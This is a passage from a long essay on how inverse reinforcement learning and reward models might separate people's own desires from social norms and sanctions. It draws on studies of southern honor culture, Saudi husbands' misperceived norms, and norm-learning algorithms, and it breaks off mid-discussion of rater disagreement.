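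In all three experiments, the student walked down a narrow hallway to drop off a form. One of the researchers' assistants, posing as a man working at a filing cabinet, bumped him with a shoulder and called him an "asshole." Students in a control group made the same walk undisturbed.

The first experiment had 83 participants. Observers who seemed to be doing homework in the hallway rated the southerners as less amused than the northerners (1.74 against 2.77 on a seven-point scale). The students then finished a story about a man who sees an acquaintance try to kiss his fiancée. In the second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers took saliva samples before and after the insult to measure cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which is linked to dominance and aggression. The third experiment had 148 students. A second assistant, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and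 weighed 250 pounds, walked toward the student down the middle of the hallway, where tables along the walls left room for only one person to pass. The assistant estimated how close the student came before giving way. Afterward, another assistant shook the student's hand and rated how domineering the student seemed.

| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
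|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which he gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |
| Rated dominance (higher is more domineering) | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

An IRL system would draw different conclusions from different parts of this table. If it saw only uninsulted students, it would infer that southerners yield more readily, since they gave way 33 inches sooner. If it saw only insulted students, it would infer the opposite. If it pooled all the students without recording the insult, and a third of each group had not been insulted, the averages would be about 61 inches for southerners and 64 for northerners, and it would find little difference. *When You Call Me That, Smile!* (Cohen, Vandello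 and colleagues, 1999) suggests that southern norms of politeness and violence reinforce each other, which would make calm behavior an especially poor guide to what follows an insult.

The table shows the effect of an insult but not the effect of an audience. To test the latter, Cohen and colleagues insulted some students in the second and third experiments in front of witnesses and others with nobody else in the hallway. They expected the public insult to have stronger effects, but the presence of witnesses made almost no difference to hormones, the walk down the hallway or the handshake, and the researchers merged the two groups for most of their analysis.

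Having an audience affected what students believed about their reputations. The researchers offered $100 to the student who best guessed what the man who had shaken his hand thought of him. Southerners who had been insulted in front of this man expected him to rate their masculinity at 3.05 on a five-point scale, while other southerners expected 3.48. For northerners, the figures were 3.34 and 3.47. The insult did not change how masculine southerners considered themselves.

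So the southerners knew which witness had seen them lose face, yet they seem to have reacted about as strongly when there was no such witness. Cohen and colleagues plausibly blame their design, because the witnesses were strangers whom the student would never meet again, and they think friends or family would have mattered more. The comparison was also statistically weak, with about 20 southerners in each of three conditions. Even a private insult has one witness, the man who delivers it. And Pitt-Rivers thought that honor was also a man's worth in his own eyes, in which case some of the reaction would belong to u and would occur even with no one watching. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it is poor evidence that southern aggression is a response to sanctions.

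The second experiment also included a comparison closer to the guest's two settings. Each student said in front of two other men how strong an electric shock he would accept in a test of "toughness," then had a chance to reconsider after they had left. Nobody received a shock. Southerners chose 13 volts more in public than in private, and northerners 4 volts more, whether or not they had been insulted. An IRL system given only the public choices would overstate how much shock southerners were willing to take. The private choice was also flawed, because the student was still dealing with the experimenter, and she offered only a switch to 25 volts, the level another man had picked before supposedly dropping out.

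Several of the measures showed no effect of the insult. Insulted southerners did not read hostility into faces or ambiguous stories, choose stronger shocks or boast more on questionnaires about push-ups, drinking and fast driving. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an insult has an effect only when honor is really at stake. That may be true, but they reached this conclusion after seeing which measures showed an effect. The result from observers' ratings of emotion did not replicate in the later experiments, perhaps because students had to chew gum and keep quiet. The researchers also broadened their definition of a southerner to recruit enough people, adding Missouri and Nevada for the second experiment, then Kansas, Colorado and Maryland for the third.

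Besides a culture of honor, writers have attributed southern violence to heat, poverty and the history of slavery, and Cohen and colleagues accept that there is evidence for each of these. Their best argument for honor is that white men in the South commit more homicides that grow out of arguments than white men in the North, but not more homicides during robberies or burglaries. Heat or poverty would not obviously produce that pattern. But in Smith and colleagues' survey, Iowa students scored slightly higher on honor than South Carolina students, which is some evidence against the claim that the South has a culture of honor. The southern students in the Michigan experiments were also wealthy, had left home and were a minority on campus, which may have made them touchier. Cohen and colleagues wanted someone to repeat the experiments at a southern university.

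### What men think other men would do

A man who fights to keep his friends' respect may be wrong about what they respect. Vandello, Cohen and Ransom (2008), in *U.S. Southern and Northern Differences In Perceptions of Norms about Aggression*, proposed that such mistakes, a form of pluralistic ignorance, help southern honor persist after it has lost its practical use.

In the first of three studies, men at universities in Kentucky, Florida and Illinois read about someone being insulted. Each man estimated how likely he was to punch the offender, and how likely other men at his university were to do so. Men in both regions thought their peers were more aggressive than they were themselves, and southerners perceived a larger difference than northerners did. The second study found no evidence that southerners actively encourage others to be aggressive. In the third, men watched conflicts between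 other people, and southerners were more likely than northerners to think that bystanders were encouraging a fight.

The second and third studies together suggest that southern men perceive more encouragement than they give one another. If so, a southerner expects harsher sanctions for not fighting than he would actually face. An IRL system that watched him throw a punch would infer that he likes fighting, while an observer who knew about honor might make the subtler mistake of inferring that his friends like it.

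Vandello, Ransom and colleagues (2009), in *Men's misperceptions about the acceptability and attractiveness of aggression*, asked 30 men and 30 women at the University of South Florida to imagine a similar scenario, in which another student of the same sex spills a soda on them, mocks their university and refuses to apologize while a crowd looks on. Men put their own chance of punching the offender at 28 percent and their peers' chance at 46 percent. Women's estimates were 30 percent for themselves and 36 percent for their peers. In further studies, men overestimated how much other men would approve of an aggressive response and disapprove of a peaceful one, and how attractive women would find aggression.

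The gap between how people describe themselves and how they describe their peers could arise without any mistake about the norm. Most people like to think they are more reasonable than average, and a man may understate his own readiness to punch someone because he knows that researchers disapprove. The gap was larger for men than for women, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody spilled a real soda, so the true rate of punching is unknown. A reward model trained on men's descriptions of "what guys here would do" would learn a figure 18 points higher than their descriptions of themselves, and the study cannot establish which figure is closer to the truth.

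Hashimoto and colleagues cite the 2008 paper as showing that southerners do not personally favor aggression more than northerners and act aggressively only to avoid looking cowardly. This overstates the paper's claim, because Vandello and colleagues proposed that misperception of others' views adds to differences in internalized values. A southerner may overestimate his friends' approval of fighting and also approve of it more than a northerner does.

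### Saudi men and their neighbors' opinions

The evidence for mistaken beliefs is stronger in Saudi Arabia, where researchers corrected the beliefs and then measured behavior. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied married men's support for women working outside the home. In their national survey in early 2018, only 4 percent of young married men had a wife who worked outside the home. Husbands commonly make the final decision, so an IRL system that observed only who went to work would infer that husbands strongly oppose it.

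In 2017 the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones, in chairs arranged so that neighbors could not see the screens. Eighty-seven percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low.

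The researchers picked half of the men at random and showed them a chart of the real answers in their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers reached most of the men by phone.

| Outcome | Not shown the answers | Shown the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23% | 32% |
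| Signed up, among men who had guessed too low or exactly right | 21% | 34% |
| Signed up, among men who had guessed too high | 31% | 28% |
| Later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Later: wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Later: wife had one | 7% | 9% |
| Later: would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

The increase in employment and the fall among men who had guessed too high could both be due to chance. The difference in response between men who had overestimated support and the rest was also not statistically significant. But the overall pattern fits the explanation that men had misjudged other people's opinions, and the correction lasted until the follow-up. Men who had seen the chart then thought 57 percent of their neighbors would agree, compared with 44 percent among the others.

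The men may have told the researchers only what they thought educated foreigners wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in the national survey of about 1,500 men. Half the respondents saw three statements about the labor market and said how many they agreed with, without saying which. The other half saw the same three plus the one about women working. If the second group agreed with 0.8 more statements on average, that would mean about 80 percent supported women working, and no individual would have had to reveal his view. The list experiment estimated support at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent from direct questions. In the same survey, 92 percent of men underestimated the support of others.

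Unlike watching the guest eat alone, the experiment reduced the sanction without removing it. The chart showed a man that 13 percent of the people in the room disapproved, when he had thought 37 percent did. Behavior before and after therefore reveals only how much the sanction's deterrent effect fell, which is 0.43 on the log-odds scale. To estimate the private value of signing up, an observer must assume how that effect depends on the number of disapprovers. Suppose it is proportional to their share, and the men believed the chart. The effect then falls from 0.66 to 0.23, and the private value of signing up, compared with taking the gift card, is −0.52. If nobody disapproved, 37 percent of the men would sign up.

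On this rough estimate, most men would take the $5 even if they feared no one. Their reasons could include a wife who did not want a job, small children at home or doubts about the service. A man can support women's right to work without wanting his own wife to work, and neither attitude shows what she wants.

The chart may also have changed u, because a man who learns that nearly all his neighbors approve may start to agree with them. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working, sign-ups rose by 11 percentage points, but the group is too small for that figure to be reliable. Bursztyn and colleagues found the same overall effect when they left these men out, so persuasion of opponents cannot be the main explanation. They also found little sign that the chart had made men expect more jobs for women. The later outcomes have another weakness because husbands reported them by telephone and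 may have wanted to please the interviewer.

In early 2020, a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work conducting interviews, either by telephone from home for 200 riyals or in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. The company told all of them that it supported women's employment, and told a random half that 82 percent of young married Saudi men did too. Company records show that this information raised the share choosing the mall from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up to work there from 15 to 27 percent.

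An IRL system trained on the first group would infer that most of these women would give up at least 40 riyals a day to work from home. Some of that apparent preference came from a false belief about men that was easy to correct. But two-thirds of the better-informed women still chose to work from home, and the experiment cannot show how much this was due to convenience, their own families' views, or a social sanction they still expected after the one-sentence correction. Some may also have taken the statistic as a hint about which job the company wanted them to choose.

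Bursztyn and colleagues suspect the false belief survives because men don't discuss the subject. In a further survey of 703 married men, 38 percent said the subject came up very rarely among their male friends and relatives. These men underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, while men who discussed it very often were off by 4. The causation could also run the other way, since a man who expects disapproval has a reason to keep quiet. Either way, a system that learned from public conversation would get little evidence that the belief is false.

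### When correcting a belief changes little

Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, put a similar question to 477 students at King Saud University in Riyadh, 42 percent of them women. These students, too, overwhelmingly said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and they underestimated how many others agreed. But only 14 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women rejected the statement that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job. Students who misjudged others' views on this statement mostly overestimated support for working mothers.

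The researchers then told half the students how many of their fellow students supported women working. This changed neither the students' own opinions nor their expectations of having a job at 25 or 30. But it lowered male students' estimates of how many men at the university would disagree that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works, from 30 percent without the information to 20 percent with it. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that some men wanted to keep believing that few women would compete with them for jobs, and so found a new reason to believe it. This explanation is speculative, and the drop was the only clear effect among several comparisons.

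The lack of an effect on job plans is less of a problem for Bursztyn and colleagues than it may seem, because the averages include male students, whose own plans had no reason to depend on the information, and because students already put their chance of working at 25 above 80 percent, which left little room for an increase. In *Information and Social Norms*, Aloud, Al-Rashood and colleagues (2020) gave female Saudi students information about their classmates' ambitions, and this did raise the women's expectations of working, according to Alkhuzam and colleagues.

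Alkhuzam and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that worries about family life outweigh the norm about working outside the home. They add that the effect in Riyadh came mainly from men without children, but Bursztyn and colleagues report no striking difference between households with and without children, only weaker effects on some outcomes in households with children. The students' answers about family life show how little can be inferred from the 87 percent. A man may agree that women should be free to work, overestimate how many of his neighbors object, and still believe that his children would suffer if his wife took a job. An assistant should not treat his reluctance as only fear of the neighbors, because he also worries about his children, or as plain opposition, because he might sign her up once he knew what the neighbors thought.

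## Methods that infer norms and desires separately

Researchers in Riyadh changed what husbands believed, which let them estimate how much fear of what the neighbors would think held the husbands back. An assistant usually has only a record of what people did. Several methods infer norms and desires separately from such a record by assuming that the two differ in some specific way. The most common assumption is that people in one place share norms but each have their own desires.

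### Norms as shared causes

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) opens with a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner walk across the room to return a tray. The diner may enjoy returning trays, or may be doing what people there expect of one another. If a second diner leaves a tray behind and a third scolds her for it, the visitor learns a lot about the norm but very little about whether anyone enjoys returning trays.

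One model has an actor, who can follow a norm or not, and a judge, who can react to a violation. The norm either exists or doesn't, and each person either has the relevant desire or doesn't. An observer starts with a probability for the norm and each desire, watches what the two people do, and updates by Bayes' rule. Both people's behavior is evidence about the norm, but evidence about each person's desire comes mainly from that person's own behavior.

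The same reasoning works for a table of guests. In the earlier example, a custom of ritual refusal raises the share of hungry guests who refuse from 10 to 90 percent. An observer who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the custom exists and sees one guest refuse puts the chance that she wants to eat at 34 percent. If he then sees four other guests refuse, he becomes 94 percent sure of the custom, and the chance that she wants to eat rises to 46 percent.

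This inference depends on the guests' appetites being independent. If all five had come straight from the same wedding lunch, the observer would still infer a custom, because the model contains no other shared cause. A judge's reaction helps distinguish the two explanations. If the host's mother frowns at a guest who accepts, a shared lack of appetite does not explain the frown.

Tan and Ong compared three ways in which a norm might influence people. In the joint effect model, the norm changes what people do but not what they want, roughly Kant's separation of duty from desire. In the desire mediation model, it changes behavior only by changing desires, as Hume's view of motivation suggests. The fully connected model allows both. To see what is at stake for the guest, suppose the observer is certain of the custom, and that where it influences desires it lowers the share of guests who want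 to eat from 50 to 30 percent:

| Model | Wants to eat, before she answers | Wants to eat, after she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint effect | 50% | 49% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 29% |
| Desire mediation | 30% | 4% |

The joint effect model corresponds to u − c with a fixed u. Under desire mediation, the assistant should clear the table because a guest who still wanted to eat would probably have said so.

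To find out which model ordinary people use, Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online. The participants read about someone who leaves a tray in a restaurant and someone who drops crumpled paper in the street, each observed by a stranger who may or may not object. Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were, and how likely people were to act in each way given a norm or a desire. The researchers used these estimates in the models to predict what other participants would infer from the behavior. The table gives the correlations between predictions and answers, including those for two models that leave out norms or desires.

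| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The desire mediation model fit best for trays and the fully connected model for littering. Tan and Ong favor the fully connected model, but its average lead over the joint effect model was only 0.008, and for trays it did no better than a model without norms. Participants' estimates are better evidence for it. They thought that a norm made people more likely to want to comply, and also that it made people with the same desire more likely to comply. Many were already sure that both norms existed, so they had little to learn from compliance.

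Littering is probably the closer comparison for the guest, since a prohibition tends to oppose what people want. But the experiment tested how people reason about norms in a story, not whether their conclusions about real diners would be correct.

### Rules that depend on what came before

In a ritual refusal, the right answer changes between the first offer and the second, which neither model of the guest has captured so far. Suppose she always declines the first offer and accepts the second, and an IRL system's state description includes the dish in front of her but not the number of offers. In the system's data she accepts half the time, so it infers that she is indifferent to food.

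In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticize standard IRL for assuming that reward depends only on the current state and action, which makes the best action in a given state always the same. They give a small example where two norms require opposite actions in the same state, depending on what happened just before. Any policy that ignores the past breaks the norms half the time, and no reward function over those states can prevent this.

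Arnold and colleagues also object that IRL copies bad conduct. In their example, a shopper can buy a $30 trinket that is worth $60 to her, or steal it and risk a penalty equivalent to $100. If we ignore a small cost for time spent in the shop, she does better by stealing when the chance of being caught is below 30 percent. A system that learns from her will then learn to steal. Above 30 percent she pays, as would a shopper who thinks stealing is wrong. Arnold and colleagues want AI systems to represent norms explicitly, so that people can ask which rule a system followed and correct it.

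The same researchers describe a way to learn such rules in Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. Their method, norm inference, takes records of behavior and a list of simple facts that can be true or false at each moment. It looks for a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always," "eventually," "next" and "until." The guest's rule could be

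(not accept) until declined

The program searches for rules that are short and that distinguish the observed behavior from random behavior, which would often break a good rule. It measures a violation by the smallest number of moments that would have to be deleted from the record for the rest to obey the rule, with later moments counting for less. The program generates many rules, varies them by genetic programming, and keeps those that no other rule beats on both criteria.

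Kasenberg and colleagues use the example of a care robot to show why memory is needed. A patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot should provide care only if the latest signal was consent. The state includes a signal only at the moment the patient gives it. They trained IRL on 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each and repeated this 500 times. In every trial, the robot acted wrongly on 30 to 70 percent of steps.

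The designer could add the patient's latest signal to the state, or the number of offers in the guest's case. Kasenberg and colleagues object that a designer who knows which part of the past matters almost knows the norm already, and that if the state stored the entire past, no state would ever occur twice. This objection is good when the designer must list the states by hand, but weaker for neural networks with memory, which the researchers concede might learn what to keep. Their comparison is also one-sided, because they did not show norm inference finding the consent rule. They say it could in principle, but that the search would take a long time.

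The larger difficulty is that norm inference doesn't separate norms from desires. In another experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues applied it to simulated agents who followed no norm and just collected random rewards on a grid of 16 squares. Programs that obeyed the inferred norms often collected nearly as much reward as the agents did. The researchers count this as an advantage, since the method can describe both norm-following and reward-seeking behavior. But if a guest hates liver, the method could report a norm of always declining liver. An observer would have to check whether other guests decline it too.

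Norms can also conflict. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) starts with a list of known norms and estimates their relative weights from what people do when they cannot obey all of them. If a grandmother offers her visiting granddaughter food, "decline the first offer" may conflict with "never refuse an elder." Accepting would show that the granddaughter gives the second rule more weight, but not whether she was hungry.

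### Learning the rules of a community

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, combine explicit rules with the assumption that everyone shares them. In their simulated world, agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly if the river gets dirty. Each agent has its own reward, R, but loses something whenever it breaks a norm it believes in:

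R′ = R − Σ P(norm) · C(norm) · violation

P(norm) is the agent's belief that the norm is in force, C(norm) is how much breaking it costs the agent, and violation is 1 if the agent breaks the norm and 0 if not. The formula looks like u − c, but C(norm) is a built-in motive to comply, and nobody punishes anyone in the experiments. C(norm) is therefore closer to guilt that persists in private.

A newcomer watches three experienced agents who obey five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. For each of 68 possible norms, the newcomer calculates how an agent that wants apples and obeys that norm would plan, and how likely the observed actions would then be under the Boltzmann model. It becomes more confident in norms that make the actions more likely. The method infers only the norms and takes desires as given. At a dinner, a newcomer that assumed guests like food would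 therefore treat repeated refusals as evidence of a rule, even if the guests were just full.

After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83 percent of the norms in force, but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real. When the experienced agents obeyed just one norm, the figures were 57 percent and 6 percent. Some false norms overlapped with real ones, such as a rule with a slightly different threshold. Others were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions." For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. It also missed a real obligation to pay the cleaner, apparently because the agents who owed payment often failed to catch up with the cleaner.

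In another experiment, three agents began with little belief in any norm and tried out possible ones. Each took the others' trials as evidence that the norms existed, and they came to agree on several, many of which served no purpose. Assistants that defer to a custom whenever they are unsure could reinforce it in the same way. If enough of them decline first offers on their users' behalf, hosts and other assistants will have more reason to think that declining is the custom.

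### Constraints and contexts

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward and assumes no constraint, while inverse constraint learning starts with a known reward and looks for the constraint. The program proposes a constraint, works out how to get the most reward within it, and adjusts the constraint until the result resembles the expert's behavior. A multi-task version looks for one constraint that fits every task. If one guest wants lamb, another wants tea and a third wants cake, and all of them decline the first offer, a single rule against accepting at once explains the refusals better than three separate dislikes would.

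Most of this work concerns robots and physical safety. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, which could express a norm that treats a first offer differently from a second.

In the dinner example, the method is weak because it needs the guest's desires as an input. If the observer knows that u = 2 and she accepts 27 percent of the time, he can calculate that c = 3. If he wrongly believes that u = 4, he will calculate that c = 5, so any error in his estimate of her desire produces an equal error in his estimate of the sanction. A strict constraint would also not fit her behavior, because she sometimes accepts.

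Closer to an audience variable is a method by Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*. It takes demonstrations that record the state, the action and the context, meaning outside circumstances that affect which norms apply. It learns one reward function for the task, one for each norm, and a function that decides how much weight each gets in a given context. With a single norm, the value of an act before audience m would be

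w₀(m) · R₀ + w₁(m) · R₁

where R₀ is the reward for the task, R₁ is the reward for complying with the norm, and the weights w₀ and w₁ add up to 1.

When the guest is alone, w₀ can be 1, and the method can learn that eating is worth 2. In company, equal weights and R₁ = −4 give the earlier value of −1. But w₁ = 0.2 and R₁ = −13 also give −1, so her behavior cannot distinguish a milder norm with more weight from a more severe norm with less. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the company stays the same. The method still needs observations of her alone to separate the value of eating from the effect of the norm.

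Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waiter at a cocktail party, who has to reach the kitchen, serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing the rest. After learning from an expert's 500 demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the expert. The method's computing time grew in proportion to the number of guests, while that of three standard IRL algorithms grew exponentially. But the waiter could see which guests wanted a drink, which an assistant can't do when guests hide their wants out of politeness.

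### Observing people in different groups

The strongest mathematical result about separating personal from social motives is recent. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each person i in a group of n people acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ / (n − 1) · Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is the person's own payoff, which they call the intrinsic reward, and the sum adds the payoffs of everyone else in the group. λᵢ is the person's altruism. At 0 she ignores the others, at 1 she values their average payoff as much as her own, and at −1 she would give up as much to lower that average by some amount as to raise her own payoff by the same amount. They assume that people know one another's payoffs and that each person is equally altruistic toward everyone.

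The input is a record of people acting together in groups with different members. In the theory, everyone follows a version of the Boltzmann model in which each person responds to how the others behave. Villin and Dimitrakakis first prove that, with data from only one group, even an observer who knows everyone's altruism can recover payoffs only up to a potential function, an ambiguity that ordinary IRL also has.

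They then prove that if the observer sees n + 1 people, each in two groups that differ enough, he can recover everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's payoffs up to a constant. To check whether a person's two groups differ enough, the observer works out how each action she could take would change the situation in each group, given the others' behavior. The matrix built from these changes must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This means her companions in the two groups must behave differently in ways that affect what follows from her actions.

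A simplified case shows why a second group helps. Suppose a cook's effective reward for handing over an onion is 0 when it benefits a colleague by 2, and 1 when it benefits another colleague by 4. If r is her own payoff from giving it away, then

r + 2λ = 0
r + 4λ = 1

The answer is λ = 0.5 and r = −1, so she loses by giving the onion away but cares somewhat about her colleagues. The first equation alone would equally fit a selfish cook who places no value on onions (r = 0). The observer also needs to know what each colleague gains, so the theorem requires seeing everyone in two groups.

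Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several algorithms on simulated games. In one set, each game had three players drawn from a pool of four. Their best algorithm estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 with data from all the groups and 0.352 with data from only one, where random guessing scores 1. Another algorithm had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so in practice one group sometimes reveals more than the theorem guarantees. The second algorithm's advantage did not carry over well to games with four players.

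A second test used a kitchen in which two of three slightly antisocial cooks worked each shift. The researchers inferred what each cook valued from the cooks' behavior, then built an AI partner with a chosen level of altruism. Their best algorithm produced partners that helped when set to be altruistic. With a competing algorithm, raising the partner's intended altruism did not improve the payoff of the player in the human role and sometimes reduced it, because the algorithm had failed to separate what the cooks wanted from how they felt about each other. All the cooks were simulated and followed the assumed model of choice. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures capture human irrationality.

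### From changing groups to changing audiences

An observer who sees the guest with several hosts cannot always separate her appetite from her fear of disapproval. The theorem is about caring for other people's payoffs, so it applies to fear of disapproval only by analogy, and a simple numerical example shows where the analogy fails.

Suppose, as before, that eating is worth 2 to the guest and that she acts in company as if it were worth −1. Her host enjoys feeding people, and her eating is worth 1 to him. In the formula for altruism,

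2 + λ · 1 = −1

so λ = −3. The method would describe a polite guest as someone who goes hungry to spite her host.

The assumption of constant altruism is also a problem because a sanction depends on who is present. With an old friend who also enjoys feeding her but has no such manners, the guest eats as freely as she does alone, and λ is 0. Since λ must be the same everywhere, the method would have to compromise between −3 and 0. Changing the audience should help the observer, but here it violates the model's assumption. The theorem also requires every group to be the same size, so it doesn't cover observations of the guest alone.

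The analogy works better if the observer goes back to treating disapproval as a consequence of eating, and the pain of a scolding as part of the guest's own payoff. Suppose the first host always scolds a guest who accepts at once, and a second host does so one time in five. If the guest acts as if eating were worth −1 with the first host and 1.4 with the second, then

u − c = −1
u − 0.2c = 1.4

and u = 2 and c = 3, as they should be. Each host now creates different dynamics, which is the kind of variation the theorem uses. For a person with λ = 0, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that two sufficiently different groups are enough to recover her payoffs up to a constant.

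This version requires both the guest and the observer to know how often each host scolds. The observer can learn this by watching hosts react to guests who accept. If every guest declines, the observer sees no reactions and cannot write the second equation.

### Learning a group's altruism as a single reward

Some researchers do not aim to separate norms from desires. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, argue that an AI system could learn a community's values as a child does, by watching people, and they use IRL to do it. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a cooking game. Each participant controlled a cook with onions close to the stove, while a partner in the other half of the kitchen had to walk much farther. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, which left them less time to make their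 own soup.

In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14. The researchers took 2,958 short records of what participants did after picking up an onion and trained a separate reward function for each group. Relative to a reward of 1 for an onion in one's own pot, the reward for the partner having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. AI agents trained on these rewards kept the difference in new kitchen layouts and in a game about donating money, for which the researchers had matched "onion" to "resource" by hand.

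The learned number merges several motives. The partner was a computer program, though participants didn't know that, and it called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. A participant might share out of concern for the partner or because ignoring a request felt rude. Researchers can't use the data to separate these reasons, because the partner called for help in both rounds in which the participant had the nearer onions. The donation game had no call for help, but the agents played it with a reward learned from people who were being asked for help. Oliveira and colleagues did not test people in the donation game, and they acknowledge that a mismatch between people's behavior and the agents' in that game would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

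The number may not be a stable cultural value either. Participants whose partner helped them in the second round, when the two had swapped sides, shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first. The standard deviations within the two groups, 0.28 and 0.21, were also much larger than the 0.10 gap between the group averages, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular participant would act. Women made up 78 percent of the White group and 52 percent of the Latino group, and the researchers note that gender may have influenced sharing.

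Even so, a single merged reward is the right aim for some systems. It depends on whose behavior the system has to produce, and for whom:

| Purpose | What the system should learn |
|---|---|
| Play a typical member of the group in a familiar setting | Norm and desire together |
| Serve at the party without offending anyone | The norm, without the guests' appetites |
| Choose food on the guest's behalf | Her desire and the norm, separately |

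Oliveira and colleagues mostly pursue the first purpose. That is reasonable if the group's conduct is worth copying, but they warn that the same method would pick up a group's prejudices. Oldenburg and Tan's design suits a serving robot better, because the robot can adopt the rule against taking the last piece without learning to want cake.

### Norms nobody breaks and sanctions nobody sees

When everyone obeys a norm, there are no violations to learn from, so methods that learn from compliance alone must assume what people would have done without the norm. Inverse constraint learning starts with a known reward, and Oldenburg and Tan assume that agents want apples. Tan and Ong's approach needs weaker assumptions, but works only if people's desires vary independently. If everyone at a table declines a dish, an observer making any of these assumptions still can't tell from the refusals whether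 the guests are polite or the dish is bad. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists how to detect prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions, and cites earlier work that estimates them statistically from past compliance.

Current language models have trouble inferring norms even when violations are clearly marked. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to use or how to queue. The model had 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own task. A red X immediately marked anyone who broke the norm, and at least one other agent did so in every learning episode. In later tests, the best model completed its task without breaking the norm 55.3 percent of the time. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they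 learned little from other agents' sanctions or compliance, and training barely improved this.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) assume that every agent learns of every sanction, which they compare to gossip spreading quickly through a community. Their agents also count it as approval when someone could punish and doesn't. Both assumptions can fail at a dinner. If the host smiles at a greedy guest and complains about her the next day, such an agent would count the host as approving, and the complaint may never reach the guest or her assistant.

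People also act on sanctions they expect but would not actually face. The observer who counted scoldings could calculate u and c only because he assumed that the guest knew the true rate. The men in Riyadh thought 37 percent of their neighbors opposed women working, when only 13 percent did. An observer who knew the true share, and assumed that the husbands knew it too, would credit each opponent with nearly three times the influence he had. He would also predict that showing the husbands the true share would change nothing, but more of them signed their wives up for job matching after seeing it.

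## What annotator disagreement says about norms in reward models

The husbands in Riyadh acted on what they thought their neighbors believed. Raters who pick the better of two AI answers may also act on what they guess others think, including the company that pays them.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan and asks what is wrong with it. The blunt answer is that the plan will lose money because the rent is too high. The tactful answer praises the idea and suggests another look at the rent. A rater who picks the tactful answer may like it better. She may prefer the blunt one but think that nobody should speak to a stranger that way. Or she may have no opinion and assume that the company wants its product to sound friendly. The developer records the same choice in all three cases, so training raises the score of the tactful answer whatever her reason.

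### Indifference that no rater has

The instructions often leave room for such differences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) explains that the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Such a rater has to imagine where she is when she reads the answer and who else is there.

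Suppose every rater privately values the blunt answer 2 more than the tactful one. Half of them imagine reading it alone. The other half imagine colleagues overhearing it, and the loss of face would lower its value to them by 4, leaving it at 2 − 4 = −2 relative to the tactful answer. With β = 1, raters in the first half pick the blunt answer with probability 0.88 and raters in the second half with probability 0.12. The average is 0.50, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the two answers equal scores, although no rater is indifferent between them.

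The learned score depends on how many raters imagine an audience:

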